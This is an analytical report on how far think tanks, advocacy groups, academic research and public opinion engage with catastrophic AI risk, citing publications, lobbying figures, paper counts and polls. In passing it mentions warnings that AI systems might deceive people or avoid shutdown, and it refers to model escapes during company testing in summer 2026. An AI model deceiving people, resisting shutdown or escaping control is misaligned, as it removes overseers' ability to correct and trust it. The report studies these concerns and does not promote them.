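Nobody appears to have published a census of what general think tanks write about catastrophic AI risk, so the evidence consists of individual publications. A census would require a full list of each institution's publications and a reliable way to pick out the relevant ones. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could do some of the sorting. It scores AI policies on how much they emphasise safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial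 policy. But "safety and security" is a broad category, so a paper on engineered plagues could score much the same as one on unreliable medical software.

RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s, has examined the risk in unusual detail. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists among its five problems non-experts using AI to build weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting as agents in their own right. Later that year, Michael Vermeer and colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule it out. People on both sides could quote that conclusion, but the study counts as engagement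 whichever side it supports.

Other well-known institutions have covered parts of the subject. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a security think tank in Washington, published a 2025 report on a misuse risk, that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. At Brookings, Mark MacCarthy took AI's existential risks seriously in a 2025 article but wanted policymakers to put more immediate harms first. The president of the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that advised California's governor after the veto of SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, found growing evidence of risks from both weapons and loss of control. It was the work of a state panel rather than a Carnegie publication, and it helped shape SB 53.

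The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, affirms the risk more directly. In September 2025 it brought about 80 people to the US Capitol to discuss AGI, including Representatives Foster and Lieu and experts from RAND and Carnegie. Its report *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes broad agreement that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could threaten global stability, though participants disagreed about what AGI meant and when it would arrive. Several speakers warned that AI systems might deceive people or avoid being shut down if that helped them reach their goals. The policy options include rehearsing for a loss of control and setting up a government centre for AI risk, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Speakers were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", a comparison Torres had used at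 the House hearing three months earlier.

That report is part of a series on AI and global risks. The Future of Life Institute co-hosted the meeting and helped pay for the report, so the guests may have been more worried than most policy experts. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts from RAND and Carnegie shared the majority view, so the report isn't evidence of either institution's position.

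The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, disputed the risk but still proposed preparing for it. In December 2023, at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", its analyst Hodan Omaar argued that talk of "God-like AI" was misleading. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) compared such talk to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But Omaar also wrote that experts disagreed about AGI and that policymakers had no way of knowing who was right, so they would have to deal with the possibility. Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would design tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a plan in case it came.

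ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, took a similar position at the April 2026 roundtable, dismissing Representative Crane's fear but supporting public funding for safety research. ITIF has therefore engaged with the risk more than a think tank that has never mentioned it, and it supports some of the same remedies as people who are far more worried.

These institutions are not a representative sample. Most are American and have long experience of weapons or technology policy, so they are among the most likely to write about catastrophic AI risk. The results might be quite different for the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation, Bruegel and Chatham House. The examples also don't show how much of these institutions' attention the subject gets. RAND publishes hundreds of reports a year, and two about AGI and extinction could be a tiny part of its output. Still, it is fair to conclude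 that catastrophic risk has reached some of Washington's most respected think tanks, and that misuse is the easier subject for them to take up.

### What organisations leave out in public

Publications may also understate how worried their authors are. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about existential risk obscure the subject in public. He admits that CeSIA did the same when it removed the page about risks from its website, which made it look slightly more institutional, and cut a detailed explanation of the dangers from its "red lines" campaign material. He now regrets both decisions.

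Segerie's main example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for red lines on AI, and he says they take catastrophic risk seriously in private. Their text refers repeatedly to "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but names no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign. He pushed for the text to name the risks, and CeSIA ended up sending its own submission, which named them.

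The drafters wanted the letter to get them a hearing, and worried that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a danger the officials did not believe in. The concern is reasonable, because an official with no opinion about extinction may still support incident reporting or independent testing, and an organisation that gets a first meeting can explain more at the second. Segerie accepts that being less blunt at first sometimes makes sense, and that international institutions give purely campaigning groups only limited access. The right tone also depends on the audience. After the AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball reported that many people in global policy circles regard "AGI" as an American imperialist idea, and that talking about it can discredit the speaker.

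But officials are unlikely to guard against a danger that nobody describes to them. Segerie adds that if nobody remembers the reason for a recommendation, it is easy to drop when it becomes inconvenient. The June 2025 hearing supports his view, since three of the four members who raised loss of control drew on organisations that had discussed it openly. Segerie suggests cautious groups could invite researchers who are willing to be blunt. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, has arranged for policymakers to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. Segerie says some left shaken.

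Green-Lowe describes similar behaviour in Washington. He believes that some organisations focused on catastrophic AI risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests, partly to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks that if the disguise works, nobody will think of calling the organisation in an AI emergency, and if it doesn't, the organisation looks dishonest. By September 2026 Cruz was helping to draft a bill on catastrophic risk, so speaking openly is probably safer than it was when Green-Lowe was writing.

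Both witnesses ran advocacy groups and argue that donors should spend more on advocacy, so they benefit if other organisations look timid. Neither names the organisations, so nobody can compare what the staff say in private with what their employers publish. A vague text can also have innocent explanations. Ten organisations that write a letter together may keep only what all ten accept, and a few employees may be much more worried than their employer. Segerie gains nothing from his admissions about CeSIA, so they are more convincing than his claims about others.

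An omission can also look worse than it is. Segerie quotes the campaigner Connor Leahy, who complained that an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* did not mention superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. The full report, published a few months later, assessed loss of control at length.

### Who pays for the work

Specialist groups depend heavily on a few donors. The best known is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds more established institutions. It gave $55 million to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Future of Life Institute, which received a gift of more than $600 million, is another large donor.

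Because the field has so few donors, a handful of funding decisions can determine a group's future. Most of the field's institutional donors declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, and Green-Lowe expected its staff would soon have to look for other jobs. Segerie does not know the donors' reasons, but he thinks they find research safer to support because an unread paper only wastes some effort, while a clumsy campaign might make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a bad law. He replies that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed.

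Technology companies also fund think tanks. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that Bruegel is among the recipients. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, places ITIF in the same network. Such funding does not prove that a company changed a think tank's conclusions, because donors also seek out institutions that already agree with them. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's support for the Federation of American Scientists.

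Companies spend much more on lobbying than the specialist groups could afford. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in one year for AI-related work. If each of the 258 people in Green-Lowe's count cost $200,000 a year, the whole American field would cost about $52 million. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 technology companies spent about $20 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta.

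These sums do not measure opposition to safety rules, because companies also lobby about copyright, chips and data centres, and they do not all want the same thing. Anthropic, whose spending on AI lobbying rose especially fast, publicly endorsed California's SB 53, so Segerie oversimplifies in writing that industry lobbyists are united in wanting less regulation.

### Who gets the meetings

The clearest evidence about access comes from Brussels, where senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) confirms the figures Segerie quotes for the European Commission in 2023, when senior officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Google had ten of the industry meetings.

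Members of the European Parliament met a slightly wider range of people. They registered 277 meetings on AI between January and early October 2023, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. The busiest month was March, when members were proposing rules for general-purpose AI and registered 67 meetings.

Papers released by the Swedish government show what some of the companies wanted. Google asked for the AI Act to cover only the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Both of Microsoft's requests matter for catastrophic risk, because outside experts may find dangers that a developer has missed or played down, and the escapes of summer 2026 happened during testing.

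In November 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the final law, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had largely succeeded in keeping out much-needed requirements. The final Act still placed duties on developers of the largest models, so the industry did not get everything it wanted, despite having seven times as many meetings as civil society. The 12 civil society meetings were probably not all about catastrophe either, since Corporate Europe Observatory's own account of AI's harms concentrates on discrimination, energy use and the power of a few large companies.

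No later count of this kind covers AI alone, but broader counts suggest that the imbalance persists. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, found that 16% of the new Commission's meetings on all subjects were with civil society. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that 13 commissioners involved in a drive to simplify EU rules held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society. Technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Marinescu reports that the largest companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in those six months.

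The technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying also rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Segerie cites an estimate that this pays for the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists on the EU's digital laws, many more than the 489 people in McAleese's worldwide list. Some people on that list work for the European AI Office and are lobbied themselves.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several digital laws, including the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with companies' lobbying papers and finds close matches. These matches do not prove that the companies caused the changes, since the German government and the insurance industry had also asked for some of them. Most of the matches concern personal data, which has little to do with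 catastrophic risk. The Commission's powers over the largest AI models, which matter far more to that risk, still took effect in August 2026.

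## How much academic research deals with it?

The share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences that dealt with making advanced AI safe rose from about 0.3% in 2019 to about 8% in 2026. Only a small part of this work is explicitly about catastrophe. Researchers have counted safety papers most carefully in machine learning, the field that produces frontier AI, and the evidence for other disciplines is much weaker.

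### Safety papers at three conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers as journals do. Three of the most prestigious are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a team had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper these three had accepted since 2019, 55,794 in all, and sort them into four categories:

- safety, meaning work on the dangers of frontier models and on AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended
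- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which takes in everything else

The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety category, most of them recent.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
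| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, which explains some of the rise in the number of safety papers but none of the rise in their share. The share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024. By then, researchers had time to react to both the public warnings of 2023 and ChatGPT, which gave them a capable model to experiment on. The figures don't show how much each contributed to the growth.

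Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same trend while arguing that the safety field has too much influence and has drawn attention away from harms that AI already causes, especially to Black people. Among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including the three above, the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share about ethics. Such similar results from people with such different aims are reassuring. But both studies used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and similar definitions of safety, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. When Silva had a Google model repeat part of the work, the two models agreed closely on which papers deserved a second look, but only moderately on whether safety was central to a paper.

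The three-conference team also divided the safety papers into 17 subfields.

| Subfield | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
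| Safeguards | Stop models from giving harmful help | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI on work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could do serious harm | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people to pursue their own goals | 34 |
| Policy and governance | Design rules for AI and its developers | 26 |
| Control | Limit the damage that an untrustworthy model could do | 9 |
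| Biorisk | Study how AI affects the danger from pathogens | 3 |
| Six other subfields | | 140 |

Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control and biorisk are the subfields most plainly about catastrophe. Together they account for 101 papers, or 0.2% of everything the three conferences accepted. Silva found only 28 such papers at ten conferences up to 2025, and concluded that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

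That conclusion is too strong, because each paper was assigned only one main subfield. Someone who fears loss of control may study interpretability hoping to catch a model that hides its intentions, and their paper would be counted only under interpretability. But another researcher could use the same methods to find out why a chatbot gets dates wrong. The share of papers that bear on catastrophe is therefore between 0.2% and 4.2%, and reading titles and abstracts won't narrow that range much. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

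The count also omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. It measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning rather than how much safety research exists. It probably understates biorisk research the most, since people who study pathogens have little reason to publish at a machine-learning conference and may not want to publish the most worrying results at all.

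### Why other counts give different shares

The most often quoted figure, which is older and lower, comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. It put safety at about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 30,000 articles. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the total number of AI articles at about 1.2 million.

The 2% and 4.2% figures come from different counts, so they don't show that the share has doubled. From 2019 to 2022, the years both counts cover, safety made up only 0.7% of papers at the three conferences, while ETO's share was roughly three times as high. The main reason is ETO's broad definition, which includes bias, explainability and the reliability of ordinary systems. However, ETO's denominator lowers its share, because it includes AI research of every kind. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about a tenth of all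 English-language AI research is about medicine, and a hospital team that trains a program to spot tumours has less reason to write about AI safety than a team that builds chatbots.

| Count | What it covers | Years | Definition of safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference team | 55,794 conference papers | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 4.2% |
| Silva | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 3.1% |
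| ETO, early figures | About 1.2 million articles | 2017–2022 | Broad | About 2% |
| ETO, latest figures | About 1.85 million articles | 2019–2024 | Broad | About 3% |

An average over several years can also hide growth. ETO found that the number of safety articles rose 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole rose 121%, so safety's share must have nearly doubled. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of AI research.

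The 3% in the table is an estimate from ETO's latest figures by country. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total by ETO's count, which puts the total at about 56,000. Safety made up about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. The number of Chinese safety articles grew 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American ones. ETO counts only work with an English title and abstract, so it misses research published only in Chinese.

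These editions can't be reliably compared with one another. The American share of safety articles was 30% in the 2018–2023 figures and 21% in the 2019–2024 figures, although the two periods share five years. The research itself can't have shifted that much in one year. ETO improved its records of where authors work between the two editions, and similar changes may also account for some of the rise from 2% to 3%.

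Whether 2% or 3% is small is a matter of opinion. When Semafor reported ETO's original figures, its reporter noted that 30,000 papers could seem like plenty for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T. He also pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a donor that worries about AI risk. ETO's broad definition of safety research makes the share larger, which counts against any suspicion that the centre wanted the field to look neglected.

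### Who writes the papers

If specialists in AI safety had written nearly all of these papers, the growth would show only that a small community had become more productive. To test this, the three-conference team searched the full text of the safety papers for organisations, training programmes and funders known for AI safety work. A language model then checked whether each match was a tie, such as an author's employer or a grant, or just a passing mention.

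In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the number of papers clearly grew both with ties and without them, the latter from four to 804. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the ties, which would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. It also chose the list of organisations, so it would have missed backing from any group not on the list.

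Most safety papers at these conferences therefore come from people outside the dedicated field. The papers also depend much less on a few donors than AI safety think tanks do. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder, but that is about 5% of the total.

Ordinary academics have clearly taken up the techniques of AI safety, but it is less clear that they share the worry behind them. A doctoral student with no view about extinction may study ways to trick a chatbot because the model is free to download, the experiments take a few weeks and conferences accept such papers. Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. Safety research therefore shows that academics are paying attention to the subject, but it is not evidence that they are concerned about the risk, though people who are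 concerned can still use the results. Surveys are needed to find out what AI researchers believe about the risk.

Researchers on AI ethics form a separate community, and many of them object to the emphasis on catastrophe. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences. In their network of 4,564 authors, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Roytburg and Miller attribute the division partly to the argument that focusing on unlikely future disasters diverts money and talent from people whom AI is harming now. Researchers who make this argument are also engaging with catastrophic risk.

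### Companies and universities

Companies publish fewer safety papers than universities, but other researchers cite the companies' papers far more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities strong in AI. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

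Both shares are much higher than ETO's because the researchers covered only generative AI and a few leading institutions, and because "reliability" includes mundane faults such as invented facts. The gap in influence is more striking, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

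Company researchers concentrate on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while academics do most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues think both groups neglect what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of existential-risk thinking, which they say directs attention to speculative dangers inside the model. In their view, the response to catastrophic risk has come at the expense of other problems.

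Publications are a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate site, which Finke had not searched, and that companies keep secret most of their work on making frontier models more capable. If a company publishes its safety research but not the rest, safety will look like a larger share of its work than it is.

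### Economics

Critics have complained more about neglect in economics, which matters because governments listen to economists. In April 2026 one critic, a physicist, wrote that probably fewer than a dozen economists were taking "transformative AI" seriously. The term means AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The number is too low. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading network of American economists, held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. The resulting volume has sixteen studies by more than two dozen authors, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that economists need to "radically increase our attention to AI". They asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative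 AI exists, so contributing a chapter doesn't show that an author expects it.

Few of the chapters are about catastrophe. Most deal with growth, wages, competition, taxes and the organisation of firms. Some describe other serious dangers, such as a decline in reliable information when AI removes the incentive to produce it. One chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is mainly about extinction. The editors' own list of priorities, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), has similar proportions, with safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for the field.

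*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the literature and mentions seven works on AI and growth but only two that weigh growth against danger. Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, co-wrote one of the two, which shows that it can be best for society to adopt a powerful technology slowly when its harms are uncertain. The physicist blames Acemoglu for discouraging other economists by predicting that AI would add very little to the economy over ten years. But Acemoglu's doubts about AI's economic effects haven't kept him from working on its dangers, and he is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

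The best survey of the economics profession is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which questioned 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average they gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast for that scenario was annual economic growth of about 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected about 2.5%.

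Existential risk came up only in some of the written explanations, as one of the reasons growth might be extreme. The questions gave respondents little reason to mention it. They covered output, employment and inequality, and six policies, including job retraining, a universal basic income and a "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI. None of the six was meant to make AI safer. We can learn a good deal from the survey about how economists think AI will affect the economy, but we can't infer that they dismiss catastrophe.

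Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, analysed 1.25 million posts from an anonymous forum where economists gossip about jobs and research. Discussions of AI research were less open-minded than those of other topics, but they became more open and curious over time, especially from around 2018. The study measures attitudes to AI as a research topic and does not cover risk. People who post on the forum are also unlikely to be typical of the profession.

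### Political science, law and philosophy

None of these counts gives a share for political science, international relations, law or philosophy. Scholars in these fields seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, so the 26 policy papers at the three conferences show little about them. ETO leaves out most policy research, and also purely moral arguments, such as an article claiming that developers should build AI on utilitarian principles. Measuring these fields fairly would require searching each discipline's journals separately, using a definition that includes arguments about institutions and values.

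Of these fields, philosophy has most clearly engaged with the subject. Roytburg and Miller trace the field of AI safety back to thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about superintelligence years before chatbots became popular. Philosophers have also produced some of the most careful arguments on both sides, including Carlsmith's case that AI systems will seek power and Thorstad's criticism of it. These examples show that the discussion is serious, but not how many philosophers take part in it.

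Political scientists and lawyers may have been slower because other questions about AI offer them more material. Chueri and Törnberg found enough parliamentary speeches on AI and work to compare parties and countries, but a similar study of speeches about extinction might have had too few to analyse. Strauss and colleagues report that developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by early 2025, which gave legal scholars real disputes to examine, while almost no cases about loss of control had reached the courts.

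### What slows academics down

Research takes time to appear and more time to enter the databases. ETO's August 2026 update reached only the end of 2024, so it missed the two years in which safety's share at the main conferences doubled. Delay particularly affects economists who rely on data, because by the time they have measured the effects of one generation of models, people are using another. But delay can't be the main reason so few papers deal with catastrophe, because academics can move quickly when they want to. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886% over the period.

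Access is a more serious obstacle to studying frontier models directly. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, what goes wrong, and how the models perform in internal tests. Outsiders can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but often can't examine how it works. Companies that partner with universities often require approval before the academics publish. The escapes of summer 2026 happened during the companies' internal testing, where independent researchers could not have observed them.

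Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access in stages. Approved academics would see limited samples of the data, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. In return, the companies would get some legal protection, since their records might otherwise become evidence against them. This would help people who study how models behave, but it would make little difference to philosophers or legal scholars, who can work on most questions about loss of control without special access.

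Incentives differ between disciplines. Technical safety research is good for a career, if citations are a guide. In ETO's 2018–2023 figures, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Conferences also favour results that researchers can measure on a standard test, and Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. A new way to attack chatbots meets that expectation more easily than a plan for containing a model that nobody has built yet.

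Economists face a stronger version of this preference. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled how a rational society would weigh the gains from transformative AI against the chance of extinction, and found that in some cases it would choose not to develop the technology. One of the two later wrote that journals had rejected the paper seven times without sending it to reviewers. The journal *Futures* said the topic was outside its scope. Reviewers at another journal objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. That objection would rule out almost any paper on the subject, because no one can observe how often superhuman AI has caused extinction.

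Authors are not the best judges of why journals reject their papers, and good papers on every topic get rejected. Charles Jones, who wrote the NBER chapter on existential risk, had already published on the subject in a leading economics journal. Another researcher replied that he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on how to survive a nuclear winter. If his experience is typical, journals are wary of unprecedented catastrophes in general, not just those involving AI.

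## How concerned is the public?

At the end of September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At about the same time, roughly 1% named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose interviewers named the danger and asked people how much it concerned them. The 1% comes from Gallup, whose interviewers suggest no topics and ask people to name the "most important problem facing this country today" in their own words (quoted in FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*). If most voters are concerned, a safety law is unlikely to anger them, but if few think of the subject unprompted, few will punish a legislator who ignores it.

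### Prompted concern and unprompted salience

YouGov, a polling company, has repeatedly asked Americans the same questions about AI. The 2025 figures below come from its report on its June 2025 poll. It asked the questions again between March 31 and April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Share of Americans who | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expect AI's effects on society to be negative | 34% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
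| are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 37% | 43% | 45% |

Worry grew quickly in the first half of 2025 and then levelled off, with later changes smaller than the margin of error of about four points. Most of it was mild. In April 2026 only 18% were "very" concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes and 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. A decline of oversight is close to loss of control, so a question about extinction probably misses some people who fear a loss of control that stops short of extinction.

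Gallup's open question produced very different results. The nearest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in April 2026, according to Gallup's table for that month, and at less than half a percent in July, according to Gallup (2026). More than a quarter of people named the government or poor leadership. People could give more than one answer, so those who named inflation could also name AI. The category also covers complaints about phones or social media, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI may simply answer "unemployment". But even with a generous allowance for such answers, AI would be far down the list.

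The Argument, an online magazine, polled voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

People can fear something without listing it among their priorities. In the April YouGov poll, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% expected bad effects on society and 28% on themselves. Many people seem to regard AI as a serious problem that will mostly affect others, or come later, and so as less pressing than immediate concerns such as rent.

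### After the warnings of September 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On September 16, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), possibly about the same poll. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a similar result from Politico. All three headlines describe how people felt during an alarming week. To find out whether that week changed anyone's mind, we need a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after it.

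In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. So the warnings don't seem to have changed people's general judgment of AI much, though they could have raised fear of extinction.

The clearest longer-term change is a growing political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A poll of September 18 to 21, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. This divide could lead Democrats to campaign on AI safety and Republicans to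 resist it, which would make a bipartisan bill harder to pass. In July, though, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so most had not yet tied the issue to a party.

The salience of AI barely changed in Gallup's figures. The two readings after July, apparently for August and September, were both 1%. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults, so the increase since July amounts to a handful of people, and April's reading was just as high. Some of the September interviews probably took place before Coxon resigned, and a rise in October or November is still possible. But on October 29, seven weeks after Coxon's warning, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, not AI, as voters' top priorities.

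There is less evidence from other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising worry in Britain in September. However, Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Gallup, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West. American polls are therefore a poor guide to global opinion.

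### How wording changes the answer

People can cite polls to show either that the public is terrified or that it isn't. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the Yahoo News survey, conducted by YouGov, that produced the October 2025 result in this table.

| Date | What the pollster asked Americans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
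| October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| February–March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat |
| March–April 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat |
| May–June 2026 | Is extinction from AI likely? (voters only) | About 25% likely |
| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

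Much of the gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September may come from differences in the questions. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival is much easier to worry about than something that "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which removes about 8 of the 28 points. We cannot tell from these two polls how much of the remaining 20 points reflects a real change.

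Questions about likelihood are also hard to interpret, because people readily call many catastrophes likely. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and 25% of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public gives that answer about aliens, we shouldn't take the 44% for AI as a considered forecast. When YouGov (2025) limited people to three likely causes of extinction, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, and AI ranked below all three.

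Concern is an equally imprecise measure. YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later that 45% were concerned that AI would. Because AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The difference is within the margin of error, but the figures are close enough to suggest that some people who express concern about AI are expressing a general unease about technology.

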